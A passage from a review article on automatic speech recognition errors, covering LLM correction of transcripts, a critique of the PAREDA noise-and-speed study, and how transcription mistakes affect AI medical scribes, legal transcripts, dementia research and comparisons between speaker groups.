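A cheaper option is to keep the recogniser unchanged and have an LLM correct its output, since the LLM can use the whole document. In a lecture on anthrax, Whisper wrote "annihilation" for "inhalation", and the correction step described in *AI_LectureNote* (2026) restored the right word. In a lecture on cancer drugs, however, the same kind of processing confused antimetabolites with alkylating agents, a different class of drug.

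The LLM usually receives only text, so it cannot check its strong prior against the sound. It might change a correct "hydroxyzine" to "hydralazine" if it found "hydralazine" five times more likely in that sentence. *LLM-based Generative Error Correction for Rare Words with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes such corrections, which are plausible but no longer match what the speaker said. It proposes giving the model information about the sounds and training it on synthetic recordings of rare words. *DeRAGEC* (2025) notes that the LLM often cannot restore a name that appears in none of the recogniser's guesses.

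An LLM that corrects transcripts without restrictions can make them much worse. *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (2025) applied the LLM DeepSeek v2 to transcripts of read Mandarin. The character error rate rose from 5.06% to 53.10%, mostly because the LLM added text, and the share of nouns transcribed correctly fell from 79.3% to 55.1%. The researchers then made the LLM look for errors before changing anything, correct in small steps and verify its answer. With these safeguards, the character error rate was 4.69% and 81.1% of nouns were correct, both slightly better than without any correction. However, the LLM had to process about four times as much input text as it did without the safeguards.

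Correction also depends on the quality of the first transcript. Imai and colleagues gave GPT-4 the outputs of six recognisers and asked for one corrected version. On earnings calls, GPT-4's version had a word error rate of 4%, compared with an average of 17% for the six recognisers. On recordings of children playing, its rate was 660%, compared with their average of 198%. Across all six collections of recordings, GPT-4 raised the average from 91% to 164%, while a simple program that let the recognisers vote on each word lowered it to 54%.

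Medical results are better but mixed. In *The Multicultural Medical Assistant* (2025), LLM correction removed 44 wrong medication names and 63 wrong medical problems, but added 12 medications that were not in the reference. It fixed about two thirds of the errors where the wrong term differed from the right one by fewer than five characters. Some of these errors are only misspellings, but the names of two different drugs can also be that similar.

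Restricting what the LLM may write reduces the risk. *RECOVER* lets it replace a suspect phrase only with an entry from a fixed list and forbids any other rewriting. *Dictionary-Augmented Large Language Model Postprocessing for Bilingual Code-Switched Medical Speech Recognition* tested a related idea on 3,474 utterances that contained drug names and mixed two languages. The recogniser got 32.3% of the characters wrong. Correction by an LLM alone reduced this to 16–19%, depending on the model, and applying a dictionary of medical terms first reduced it to 8–9%. A dictionary can turn a garbled drug name into a real one, but if the recogniser writes "hydralazine" when the doctor said something else, the word is a valid entry and the mistake can be found only by checking the recording.

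## What happens when noise, speed and technical vocabulary are tested on the same speech?

Someone explaining a research paper in a hurry in a noisy room gives a recogniser unclear sound, short syllables and rare words at once. *PAREDA*, published in May 2026, comes close to testing this combination. Sicheng Jin, Dipankar Srirag and Aditya Joshi of the University of New South Wales recorded people discussing technical papers, then ran the recordings through three recognisers at normal speed, at 1.5 times speed and with added white noise. They did not apply the speed-up and the noise together.

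### Three speakers and 21 papers

The speakers were an Australian student, an Indian lecturer and a student from northern China. All had experience in natural language processing (NLP), the field that develops software for handling human language. Each received 21 NLP papers, had two minutes to read each abstract and then summarised it aloud. The Australian and Indian speakers also answered questions about the papers for up to five minutes. The Chinese speaker asked the questions, and the data include only the summaries from that speaker. The recordings total 3.9 hours, in clips of under 30 seconds.

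The three recognisers were OpenAI's hosted Whisper large, CrisperWhisper and Phi-4, a Microsoft language model that accepts audio. The table shows the word error rate (WER) for each speaker.

| Recogniser | Speaker's accent | Normal | 1.5 times speed | White noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | Australian | 18.2% | 26.0% | 22.5% |
| Whisper large | Indian | 9.6% | 14.8% | 14.7% |
| Whisper large | Chinese | 15.0% | 20.8% | 21.1% |
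| Phi-4 | Australian | 8.6% | 20.8% | 14.1% |
| Phi-4 | Indian | 9.0% | 16.2% | 11.0% |
| Phi-4 | Chinese | 8.6% | 23.0% | 15.0% |
| CrisperWhisper | Australian | 5.1% | 25.6% | 10.9% |
| CrisperWhisper | Indian | 4.1% | 17.1% | 9.5% |
| CrisperWhisper | Chinese | 4.4% | 22.2% | 27.7% |

Speeding up the audio raised the WER more than noise did in seven of these nine rows. Speed also did more harm than noise for all three recognisers on two further sets, which each mix the Chinese speaker with one of the others. The two exceptions among the nine rows were both on Chinese-accented speech. CrisperWhisper's WER rose to 27.7% with noise and 22.2% with faster audio, while Whisper's was only 0.3 points higher with noise than with faster audio.

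When Jin, Srirag and Joshi sped speech up to 1.5 times normal speed, CrisperWhisper was not the most accurate of the three systems on any set. Its word error rate rose by 13 to 21 points, compared with 5 to 9 for Whisper. These results contradict their conclusion that CrisperWhisper remained the most accurate and Whisper was the least robust.

Whisper's cap of 224 tokens per window probably did not contribute to this. A 30-second clip lasts 20 seconds at 1.5 times speed, and even if the speaker talked very fast, its transcript would need only about 195 tokens. A change in pitch may have contributed, but the researchers do not specify whether their software kept the original pitch. The speed-up also keeps every syllable, unlike natural fast speech.

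### How loud was the noise?

The researchers give the noise level as "-10dB" without defining it. It could be the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in which case the noise had ten times the power of the speech, or it could mean that the noise was 10 dB quieter than the speech, in which case the speech had ten times the power of the noise. They may instead have set the noise to a fixed level in every file, which would give a quiet speaker a lower SNR than a loud one.

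Judging by tests that state the SNR, the noise in PAREDA was probably mild. It raised Whisper's WER by only 4 to 6 points, on harder speech than the read speech used in *Stride-k Subsampling* (2026). In that paper, white noise raised the WER of Whisper large v3 from 4.2% to 5.0% at 10 dB, 7.3% at 5 dB and 15.3% at 0 dB. In *ASR Under Noise* (2025), Whisper tiny, the smallest version, had a WER of 60% on clean Javanese speech, 72% at 10 dB and 149% at −10 dB.

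A fixed noise level might also explain the exception. All three recognisers lost more accuracy to noise on the Chinese speaker than on any other set, which would happen if that speaker's recordings were quieter. The accent could have the same effect, and one speaker per accent is too few to tell which is responsible. Whisper's normal-speed WER for this speaker is 15.04%, identical to its figure for the mixed Australian and Chinese set, which may be a copying mistake.

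### Reference transcripts that began as CrisperWhisper's output

Jin, Srirag and Joshi made their reference transcripts by running CrisperWhisper on the recordings and correcting its output by hand. *A Recorded Debating Dataset* (2017) reports that starting from a recogniser's draft can halve transcription time but can also introduce bias if the corrector is not careful.

If the corrector overlooks one of CrisperWhisper's mistakes, the mistake is scored as correct, and a recogniser that heard the right word is marked wrong. *StalePO* (2026) measured how closely corrected text follows a draft in translation. When people corrected machine translations from English to Hindi, 55.3% of the results were closer to the draft than to another model's translation, 2.3 times as many as were closer to the other translation.

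The scores in PAREDA fit such a bias. On the harder part of LibriSpeech, the audiobook collection, all three recognisers had a WER of about 4%. On the research discussions, Whisper's WER was two to five times as high, while CrisperWhisper's barely rose. Part of this gap may be legitimate, because CrisperWhisper transcribes the fillers and repeats in a verbatim reference, while Whisper usually omits them.

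The same bias would exaggerate how much CrisperWhisper's accuracy drops on altered audio. At 1.5 times speed, it makes different mistakes from those in its original draft, so it no longer benefits from the errors left in the reference. The bias can't explain the whole effect of speed, because Phi-4 never had that advantage and its WER still rose by 12 points on the Australian speaker.

The researchers checked the references by having a second person correct ten transcripts. The two versions differed by 2.77%, which the researchers describe as high agreement. But if both people started from the same draft, any mistake they both missed would count as agreement.

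### Which words went wrong

For a closer look at the errors, the researchers used 77 sentences and Whisper tiny. The table shows some of its substitutions.

| Spoken | Written | What the speaker meant |
|---|---|---|
| parser | person | software that analyses a sentence's grammar |
| stemmers | standard | programs that cut words down to their stems |
| low resource | only source | (of a language) with little data to train on |
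| n grams | enzymes | sequences of n words |
| right | ripe | correct |

The first four are what you would expect when a strong prior outweighs weak evidence from the sound. "Ripe" is harder to explain, because "right" is far more common. "Ripe" and "enzymes" both came from the sentence about n-grams, so "enzymes" may have made "ripe" more likely.

A program then sorted the errors by type of word:

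- 241 involved function words such as "a", "do" and "can".
- 131 involved short filler tokens, meaning "uh", "um" and single letters.
- 54 involved words related to communication, including NLP terms such as "prompting" and "dialogue".
- 49 involved words the program could not classify, many of them non-words such as "afimouth".

These counts do not match the stated total of 734 errors. The researchers give the first three classes as 29.3%, 16% and 6.6% of all errors, which implies a total of about 820. They also write that some counts "rose" or "climbed" without saying from what, so they may have updated only some of the figures from an earlier draft.

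The 131 filler errors combine added and missing tokens. Most were probably missing, as is usual with Whisper, but the number of false fillers it wrote can't be determined from the count, nor can the number of errors of each of the four kinds. Some of the errors may not involve fillers. When "n grams" became "enzymes", for example, the program would probably have counted the lost "n" as a filler error because it is a single letter.

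The researchers also write that missing articles and prepositions dominate the function-word errors, but 44% of those errors were added words and 40% were missing ones.

### How much harder are technical terms?

The researchers also compared 54 NLP terms with 46 grammatical words. They report average error rates of 45.8% for the terms and 7.6% for the grammatical words, and conclude that the terms are six times as hard to recognise. They calculated an error rate for each word and then averaged those rates, so a term used once counts as much as one used twenty times. If a recogniser gets one term wrong in its only use and another right in all nine of its uses, the average error rate is 50%, although only one use in ten was wrong.

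Pooling all the uses gives a different result:

technical terms: 35 errors ÷ 117 uses = 30%

grammatical words: 62 errors ÷ 966 uses = 6.4%

The ratio is then 4.7 instead of 6. Because there are so few errors, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 3 to 7, assuming each use is independent. Technical terms are therefore clearly harder for Whisper tiny, but we can't tell from these data how much harder.

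Errors on the listed technical terms have little effect on the overall WER, as with names in the dictation study. They make up 35 of the 734 errors, or about 5%, while function words account for about a third.

The reported analysis covers only one small model on unaltered audio. If noise and speed make a recogniser rely more on its prior, errors on "parser" should rise faster than errors on "person" as the audio gets worse. The recordings could have been used to test this, but there is no count of technical errors in the noisy or sped-up versions.

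### What fine-tuning gained

The researchers fine-tuned four sizes of Whisper, first on GLOBE, a collection of English sentences read aloud in 164 accents, and then on part of PAREDA itself.

| Whisper size | Original | After GLOBE | After PAREDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 22.2% | 24.0% | 12.9% |
| Small | 15.0% | 18.0% | 6.7% |
| Medium | 13.5% | 15.8% | 4.5% |
| Large | 15.4% | 16.4% | 4.9% |

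Training on many accents made models of every size worse, while training on less than four hours of research discussion more than halved the WER of the three larger models. But the researchers do not describe keeping any speaker out of the training set, and there was only one speaker per accent, so the models had almost certainly trained on the voices in the test. They may also have trained on other clips about the same papers, with the same technical terms. The gain would probably be smaller for a new speaker.

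The second stage lowered the WER by 11.1 to 11.5 points at every model size. The similar gains suggest that the models learned something simple, such as writing fillers and repeats the way the references do. Nobody tested the fine-tuned models on the noisy or sped-up audio, so the results don't show whether the training made them more robust.

### Is speed worse than noise?

In PAREDA, speeding up these three people's recordings by half usually did more harm than one level of white noise, which was probably mild. Other levels of speed or noise can reverse the order. *PolySpeech-100* (2026) tested speech models in more than 100 languages and dialects and found that they generally handled speech at 0.8 and 1.2 times the original speed better than noise. PAREDA's speed-up of 1.5 times is also larger than the gap in speaking rate between the slowest and fastest of the thirteen British men.

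The kind of noise matters as well. *Mind the Accent Gap* (Haq, Rudovic and colleagues, 2026) tested recognisers on banking questions from 90 speakers. The average WER was 6.0% on clean audio, 11.8% with a mixture of noise, music and babble, and 20.0% with competing speech. Competing speech did more harm even though its SNR never fell below 5 dB, while the mixture's fell as low as −5 dB. PAREDA used only white noise, so its ranking might not hold in a busy café.

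Technical vocabulary can't be ranked against speed and noise, because every PAREDA recording is about NLP and there is no everyday conversation by the same speakers to compare it with. The measures also differ. The ratio of 4.7 compares error rates on two groups of words, while the results for speed and noise are changes in WER over all words.

### Testing the three together

To find out whether two problems make each other worse, researchers need four versions of the same speech: unaltered, noisy, fast, and both noisy and fast. They can then calculate the interaction:

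interaction = WER(both) − WER(noisy) − WER(fast) + WER(unaltered)

Zero means that the two effects simply add up. A positive result means that the combination is worse than the sum.

Cheema, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Guided Design of Low-Context Speech Probes for Cochlear Synaptopathy*, used this design to test how well 36 human listeners identified consonants in nonsense syllables. Shortening the syllables to 40% of their length lowered accuracy by 2.1 points in quiet and 11.7 in noise, an interaction of 9.6 points. The listeners got every unaltered syllable right in quiet, so the quiet test may have been too easy to show the full effect of shortening.

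Whisper may have a similar weakness. *Stride-k Subsampling* discards every second position early in the encoder, which leaves about as many positions per word as if the speech were twice as fast. This raised the WER of Whisper large v3 from 4.2% to 4.8% on clean speech and from 15.3% to 39.9% at 0 dB, so the increase was 24 points larger in noise. The effect of real fast speech could be different, because Whisper was not trained with missing positions.

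Combined effects can also be smaller than the sum of the separate ones. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) tested voice assistants on simulated customer-service calls with noise, varied accents and interruptions. The separate drops in success rate added up to 16 points for both Google's and xAI's assistants, but the combined drop was 15 points for Google's and 10 for xAI's.

A full test of noise, speed and vocabulary needs eight versions, because each of the four combinations of noise and speed must include both technical and ordinary words. Matched sentences such as "the parser failed" and "the person failed" would change only the vocabulary. Testing several levels of noise and speed would show whether the ranking changes. The speakers should also read the sentences quickly themselves, so that the recordings capture how people drop sounds in fast speech.

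Each accent group needs many speakers, as in the study by Haq and colleagues, which had at least 20 per group. Each speaker should record every sentence so that researchers can compare conditions on the same voices and words. The test also needs far more uses of technical terms than PAREDA's 117, because measuring a 30% error rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 320 uses in each condition.

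The reference transcripts should come from people who listen to the unaltered recordings without seeing any recogniser's output. The script alone is not enough, because readers depart from it. In the dictation study by Mansoor and colleagues, the reader's speech differed from the script by 4.2% of the words, about the same as CrisperWhisper's total error rate on PAREDA.

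## What do these errors do to analyses built on transcripts?

Transcripts are often used to produce medical notes, meeting summaries for probation officers, and counts of how often people use a word. The people and software doing this work usually rely on the text without checking the recording, so errors that a listener would have caught carry over into the results.

### Why the errors are hard to spot later

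Recognisers produce fluent text even where they are wrong. In the recordings of thirteen young British men that Harrington and colleagues studied, CrisperWhisper transcribed "I did look at that" as "I didn't look at that", and "When's he coming?" as "When did you come in?" Both errors are ordinary sentences, so a reader has no reason to doubt them.

Missing words are even harder to notice. In one recording, CrisperWhisper skipped eleven seconds of speech, about 50 words, and nothing in the text marked the gap. The researchers also found 69 passages they could not make out themselves. A careful human transcriber would mark these "inaudible", but CrisperWhisper wrote words for 57 of them and skipped the other 12 without marking a gap.

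People who check a transcript against the recording can miss errors because reading a wrong word primes them to hear it. In a pilot study that Harrington and colleagues cite, people reviewed automatic transcripts of clear interview recordings, and fewer than half corrected the wrong place names and pronouns.

Summarising a transcript can also hide its errors. About half of CrisperWhisper's substitutions made no sense in context, such as "giving him an airport" for "giving him an haircut", and a reader of the full transcript might notice them. A language model that summarises the transcript may leave the odd phrase out or replace it with something plausible. *SAUCE* (2026), which proposes a way of scoring summaries, gives an example from a Spanish telephone call. In the summary of the correct text, a man named Carlos did not receive assistance. After machine translation he did not receive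 attention, and after both speech recognition and translation he himself showed a lack of interest. The overall description of the call also became vaguer. All three summaries read normally, though this is only one conversation and some of the errors came from translation.

### How small rates add up

A recogniser that seldom invents text can still affect most long recordings. Suppose it invents text in a share p of segments, and whether one segment fails has no bearing on the others. The chance that a recording of n segments contains no invented text is then

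P(none) = (1 − p)ⁿ

*Psychotic Whisper*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, applies this to the rates in *Careless Whisper*, the 2024 study of invented text in interviews. If 1% of segments contain invented text, a 100-segment interview has a 37% chance of containing none. At 1.9%, the post's figure for speakers with aphasia, the chance is 15%, and at the 1.7% given earlier, it is 18%. The table extends the calculation to other interview lengths and to a much better recogniser.

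| Segments with invented text | 20-segment recording free of it | 100 segments | 500 segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 61% |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1.9% | 68% | 15% | under 0.1% |

This calculation explains some figures from an October 2024 Associated Press report, which the post quotes. One researcher had found invented text in eight of every ten Whisper transcripts of public meetings, and a developer had found it in nearly all of 26,000 transcripts. Both were counting whole recordings. At 1% per segment, a meeting of 160 segments has an 80% chance of containing at least one invention. The figures are still anecdotal, with no stated definition of what counted as invented text.

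The assumption of independence is weak because pauses and noise cause invented text, and some recordings have far more of both. A reader commenting under the post guesses that nine in ten recordings are nearly free of errors, while noise in the tenth produces them in almost 10% of its segments. The overall rate would still be about 1%, but 90% of the interviews would be clean, instead of the 37% expected under independence.

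If inventions occurred independently, a study of 20 interviews would have about seven clean transcripts and thirteen with one or two inventions each. Under the clustered pattern, eighteen would be clean and two would have about ten inventions each. Those two would likely come from the people who pause most or were recorded in the noisiest places.

### Medical notes

The Associated Press report also covered hospitals. According to Mei and colleagues, it found that Nabla, a note-taking tool built on Whisper, had transcribed more than 7 million visits for over 30,000 clinicians. Such tools, now called AI scribes, listen to a consultation and draft a note, which the doctor is supposed to check and sign.

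In 2026 Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, warned that AI scribes were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes several of the cases. One patient read that they had demyelination, a kind of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis, when the test result was "null demyelination". Another scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one with a similar name. A third recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

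Nobody can tell from the notes alone which step failed. The recogniser could have dropped "null", or it could have transcribed the word correctly and the summarising model dropped it. "Prozac" may have been a misheard word, or either model may have invented it.

*What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), published in July by the watchdog Healthwatch, draws on a poll of 4,039 adults and 44 stories that people volunteered. In several stories, the patient noticed an error that staff had missed. One of these patients, a health professional, found a misdiagnosis in the summary of their own appointment. Volunteered stories can't show how often errors occur, and Healthwatch says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer mistakes than clinicians do in their own notes.

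UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports a study in which AI scribes' notes consistently scored lower than clinicians' notes. The gap was largest in a consultation about back pain with background noise, according to Awesome Capital's *Physicians Beat AI Scribes on Clinical Note Quality, Study Shows* (2026). Recognition errors caused by the noise could explain this, but the study had only five simulated cases, and the back pain case may have been harder for other reasons.

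Scribes seem to do better in everyday use, at least according to the doctors who use them. In a 2024 pilot, 31 physicians reviewed 356 of the notes that a scribe had drafted for them. They found omissions in 18% and invented content in 11.5%, but judged 94.7% to be free of significant errors (Medical Economics, 2026). They were reviewing their own notes, often from memory, so they probably missed some errors.

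### Mishearing or bad summarising?

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, counted scribe errors on the same material by running 142 recorded or scripted consultations, none involving real patients, through three commercial scribes. This produced 565 notes. Language models proposed possible errors, and two models from different developers then tried to refute each one that looked important. At least one error survived in 177 of the notes (31.3%). A doctor on the research team upheld 20 of 21 surviving errors, and an independent doctor upheld all 12 in a separate sample.

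Two of the three scribes listened to audio. The third received written transcripts, so it could not mishear anything, but 21.3% of its notes contained an error, compared with 40.4% and 42.3% for the other two. The products also write their notes in different ways, so the difference does not measure mishearing, and Fox and colleagues decline to rank them. Part of the gap comes from names, sexes and dates that the scribes made up to fill blanks. Without those errors, the rate falls from 21.3% to 18.4% for the scribe that read transcripts and from 42.3% to 30.3% for the worse of the two that listened.

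Fox and colleagues do not assign each error to a stage, so the last column of this table is inferred from what the scribe received and whether the wrong word sounds like the right one.

| In the consultation | In the note | Scribe received | Probable source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor prescribes Cetraben, a skin cream | cetirizine, an antihistamine | audio | mishearing |
| Patient takes ibuprofen for cramps | nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug | audio | unclear |
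| Patient's answer about allergies is inaudible | a definite aspirin allergy | audio | invention at either stage |
| Doctor suggests a thumb splint, then withdraws it | splint applied | transcript | summarising |
| Doctor tells the patient it looks like gastroenteritis | no diagnosis | transcript | summarising |
| Telephone call, so no examination | examination findings | audio | summarising |

In the aspirin example, a few unclear words could affect treatment for a suspected heart attack. The patient had chest pain, and a false record of an allergy could lead doctors to withhold aspirin.

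The reported error rate depends heavily on how strictly the reviewer defines an error. Fox and colleagues had the same model review the same proposed errors in a fifth of the notes under two instructions. When told to reject any proposed error it could defend rejecting, the model found errors in 27.8% of the notes. When told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want to correct, it found errors in 96.5%. A rate of one note in three is therefore near the low end of a wide range, and a vendor's error rate means little without the instruction used to produce it.

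Automatic checks are poor at finding omissions. In related tests by Fox and colleagues, language models compared a note with its transcript. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.79 to 0.94 at recognising notes with added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 at recognising notes with something missing. Such a check cannot find a word that the recogniser dropped, because the word is missing from the transcript too.

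Great Britain relies on doctors to catch the errors AI scribes make. A scribe that summarises a consultation for a clinician to review does not count as a medical device there, and that ruling depends on the review taking place. *AI Scribes in the NHS* (Bird & Bird, 2026) reports that the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates risks to patients in England, opened a formal investigation of scribes in hospitals on 6 August 2026.

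### What a little noise does to a note

*Beyond WER* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how noise affects consultation notes. The researchers added either steady background sound (an office, a cafeteria or traffic) or other people's speech to 272 simulated consultations in English. Whisper large v3 transcribed each version, and a language model with fixed settings turned each transcript into a structured note. A second language model scored the notes from 1 to 5 against a list of facts that physicians had checked. The researchers called a note unsafe if it scored 1 or 2, which meant it had at least one high-risk mistake.

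| Added sound | Word error rate | Unsafe notes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 13.6% |
| Steady sound, 15 dB | 17.3% | 27.2% |
| Steady sound, 10 dB | 18.0% | 25.7% |
| Steady sound, 5 dB | 20.6% | 40.4% |
| Other speech, 10 dB | 30.0% | 78.7% |
| Other speech, 5 dB | 54.7% | 91.5% |

The mildest noise raised the word error rate (WER) by less than one point but doubled the share of unsafe notes. The errors that made notes unsafe were small. "Three or four flights of stairs" became "three or four steps", which makes a fairly fit patient sound severely limited, and "two hours" became "two days". In another case, the transcript dropped the "don't" from a patient's statement that they did not see a circular rash, so the note recorded a symptom the patient had denied.

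The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because a language model did the scoring and slightly stronger noise gave slightly fewer unsafe notes. The experiment also lacks a comparison with a harmless change, such as transcribing the clean audio with a different recogniser of equal accuracy. That would change a few words too, and might have raised the number of unsafe notes.

The researchers then added a second step, which deletes any safety-related statement that has no word-for-word support in the transcript. At 5 dB, this lowered the share of unsafe notes from 40.4% to 33.5% with steady sound and from 91.5% to 71.0% with other speech. The limited gain makes sense, because when the recogniser has wrongly written "two days", the transcript supports the error word for word.

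In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) had clinicians compare correct and automatic transcripts of doctor-patient conversations and label each difference as having no, minimal or significant clinical impact. WER and a range of other standard scores correlated poorly with the labels.

### Why some summaries survive many errors

In other experiments, transcription errors did little harm to summaries. Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks*, turned existing transcripts into synthetic speech and added echo and office noise at five levels. They transcribed this audio with a small version of Whisper, which gave WERs from near zero to about 90%. Four language models then used the transcripts to summarise meetings, answer questions about interviews and court cases, and label each remark in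 a meeting by its function, such as asking or stating.

Summaries began to score significantly worse than those made from a perfect transcript at a word error rate (WER) of around 20%, though this threshold varied from 7% to 30% between models. GPT-4o-mini wrote the best summaries when there were few errors but fell behind the others when there were many. The models labelled remarks badly even with perfect transcripts, so their scores had little room to fall, and the apparently higher tolerance for errors on this task is misleading.

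*Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), a review of two competitions on transcribing meetings with distant microphones, reports similar findings. Systems with very different accuracy received nearly the same summary scores, and the review concludes that summaries are a poor way to test a recogniser. The results of *Afrispeech-Dialog* (2025), which covers medical and general conversations, fall in between. Summaries of automatic transcripts were as similar to the reference summaries as those made from human transcripts, but a language model usually graded them 2 to 5 points lower.

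These results don't really conflict with the noise experiment. In Jiang and colleagues' test, all the steady-noise results have WERs between 16.5% and 20.6%, and the share of unsafe notes tripled over that range. Shapira and colleagues found little significant decline for some models in the same range, but they measured the general quality of a summary, not whether it contained even one dangerous mistake.

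The difference comes from repetition. People mention the main topic of a meeting many times, so a model can recover it from the words that were transcribed correctly. A dose, a date or a "not" usually occurs once, so if it is misheard, the model can't recover it from the rest of the conversation. A vague summary can also hide the lost facts, as in the Spanish call, because it can leave them out and still be accurate.

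Shapira and colleagues also tested which words matter by correcting one kind of word at a time. They divided the improvement in the score by the square root of the reduction in WER, which favours corrections that change few words. For GPT-4o-mini's summaries, this ratio was 0.50 for names, 0.31 for nouns and 0.07 for verbs. Names also had the highest ratio for question answering with all four models. This is a problem because recognisers tend to get names wrong more often than other words.

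With only 35 meetings in the summary test, a real drop could fail to reach statistical significance, and the models date from 2024. The tolerance figure is therefore a reasonable guide if you only want to know what a meeting was about, but not if you need to know what it decided.

### Police interviews and probation meetings

In legal evidence, one wrong word can change the meaning of a statement. Harrington and colleagues give the example "I was at home", which a recogniser could transcribe as "He was at home", "I was home" or "I was not at home". Each version has one error in four words, a WER of 25%, but only the second keeps the original meaning.

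In the study's transcripts, CrisperWhisper swapped one pronoun for another in seventeen places where the rest of the passage was correct, as when "both of us" became "both of you". In a witness interview, that would change who was present. Even the most accurate of the thirteen transcripts had two wrong place names. The recordings were quiet, with one speaker at a time, so a police interview with several voices and a microphone on the table would probably be harder to transcribe. However, the study covers one recogniser and two regional accents, and the results could be better for other speakers.

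CrisperWhisper wrote words for most of the passages that three trained researchers could not understand. Harrington and colleagues cite experiments in which seeing a transcript changed what people heard in poor forensic recordings. A recogniser's guess could therefore persuade an officer or a juror that the recording contains those words. Someone should write down what they hear in a disputed passage before seeing the automatic transcript.

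Britain's Ministry of Justice already uses a system called Justice Transcribe to transcribe and summarise meetings between probation officers and the people they supervise. According to Harrington and colleagues, the ministry publishes the number of meetings and an estimate of the time saved, but no measure of accuracy. They also point out that staff may check only the summary, where a misheard word appears without the sentence it came from.

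### Speaking tests and dementia screening

A recogniser that tidies speech can remove what researchers who study how people speak want to measure. When a speaker said "for long time", CrisperWhisper wrote "for a long time". That correction would help someone reading a transcript of a business meeting, but in a language test it gives a learner credit for an "a" they left out. Recognisers also standardise dialect, for example by writing "they were" for "they was", so a study of dialect grammar would undercount dialect forms.

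Hesitations matter in dementia research because people with dementia often hesitate more, and changes in how often they hesitate may show how the condition is progressing. Standard Whisper leaves out most hesitations. After Akinrintoyo and colleagues retrained it, one model size transcribed 33% of the fillers and another transcribed 72%.

Suppose a patient says 50 fillers at each of two visits, and between the visits the clinic switches from the version that transcribes 33% of fillers to the one that transcribes 72%. The transcripts would contain about 17 fillers from the first visit and 36 from the second, so the patient would appear to hesitate about twice as much even though their speech had not changed. Standard Whisper also wrote nothing when a person spoke too quietly, so a weak voice could look like silence.

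Transcription errors can help programs that screen for dementia. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which such programs did better with uncorrected automatic transcripts than with accurate ones. This is probably because recognisers make more errors on the speech of people with dementia, so the errors themselves are a clue. But a program that relies on this clue has partly learned the weaknesses of one recogniser, so a noisy room, an unfamiliar accent or a software update could change its result even if the person's health has not changed.

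### Errors that differ between speakers

Errors that are equally common in every group make differences between groups harder to see, but more data can make up for this. When errors are more common in one group, they create a false difference, and more data only makes it look more certain.

Suppose two groups each use a certain word 10 times per 1,000 words. If the recogniser correctly transcribes 95% of the uses in one group and 80% in the other, the transcripts will contain 9.5 and 8 uses per 1,000 words. The second group will appear to use the word 16% less often, and a large study would report the difference as significant. These figures are invented, but CrisperWhisper did poorly on "Gurdwara", so a researcher using its transcripts to count how often the British speakers mentioned Sikh places of worship would have missed most of the mentions.

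Mei and colleagues measured such gaps by sending 4,342 segments from speakers with aphasia and 1,843 from a comparison group to six commercial services. WERs were 6 to 10 points higher for the speakers with aphasia on every service. The gap remained when they compared segments matched for age, gender, race, education, background noise and length.

The average hides large differences within the group. The table shows the mean WER of the six services for each type of aphasia.

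| Speakers | Mean WER |
|---|---|
| Comparison group | about 7% |
| Anomic aphasia (mild, mainly trouble finding words) | 11.7% |
| Conduction aphasia | 15.9% |
| Wernicke's aphasia | 17.8% |
| Broca's aphasia | 21.5% |
| Global aphasia (the most severe) | 30.5% |

Whisper ranked third of the six services for anomic aphasia and last for global aphasia, so the best choice of service depends on the speaker. With other factors held constant, the WER was 4.9 points higher for African American speakers than for white speakers, and 2.5 points lower for women than for men.

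Invented text was even less evenly spread. Mei and colleagues confirmed 56 cases, all from Whisper, and 53 of them came from speakers with aphasia. Invented text appeared in 1.2% of these speakers' segments and 0.2% of the comparison group's. An analysis of violent or medical language in the transcripts would find more of it among people with aphasia partly because the software had added it. The transcripts date from October 2023, so current services may well have lower rates.

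In a newer study, Cohn and colleagues found a similar gap for dementia when two sizes of Whisper transcribed 83 older adults reading commands to a voice assistant. After accounting for age and other characteristics, WER was about 14 points higher for people with dementia than for cognitively healthy people, but no higher for people with mild impairment. The larger model reduced the gap. Quieter speech and an unsteady voice were associated with more errors. A quiet voice has a lower signal-to-noise ratio than a loud one in the same room, so ordinary background noise could widen the gap.

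### What an audit should cover

Mei and colleagues recommend three changes to how people test recognisers. The first is to score transcripts at several levels of cleaning and to ask the people recorded which version they want. All six people with aphasia who answered chose the cleanest version, without fillers, fragments or repeats, because it best matched what they had meant to say. Some thought fuller transcripts could be useful in speech therapy, where the repeats show progress.

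Their second recommendation is to report results for smaller groups and for recording conditions such as pauses and background noise, instead of a single average. The third is to use several measures, including a separate rate for invented text, because WER does not measure how serious an error is.

Someone who already has a set of transcripts can apply the same ideas to a sample:

- Draw segments at random from every group and every recording condition in the study. Have someone transcribe them without seeing the automatic text.
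- Score the items that the analysis depends on, such as drug names, numbers, negations, pronouns or fillers. Count both the ones the recogniser missed and the ones it added.
- Compare the timestamps with the audio. Speech without text points to a deletion like the eleven-second one, and text without speech points to an invention.
- Check summaries and notes against the recording, because a transcript can contain the same mistake.
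- Use one version of the recogniser, with the same settings, for the whole study.

If the sample shows that a recogniser misses a word more often in one group, the count can be corrected:

corrected count = count in transcripts × precision ÷ recall

Precision and recall mean the same as for the detectors of invented text, but here they apply to uses of the word. In the example above, recall is 0.95 for one group and 0.80 for the other. There are no false uses, so precision is 1. Dividing by recall then gives 10 for both groups (9.5 ÷ 0.95 and 8 ÷ 0.80), and the difference between them disappears.

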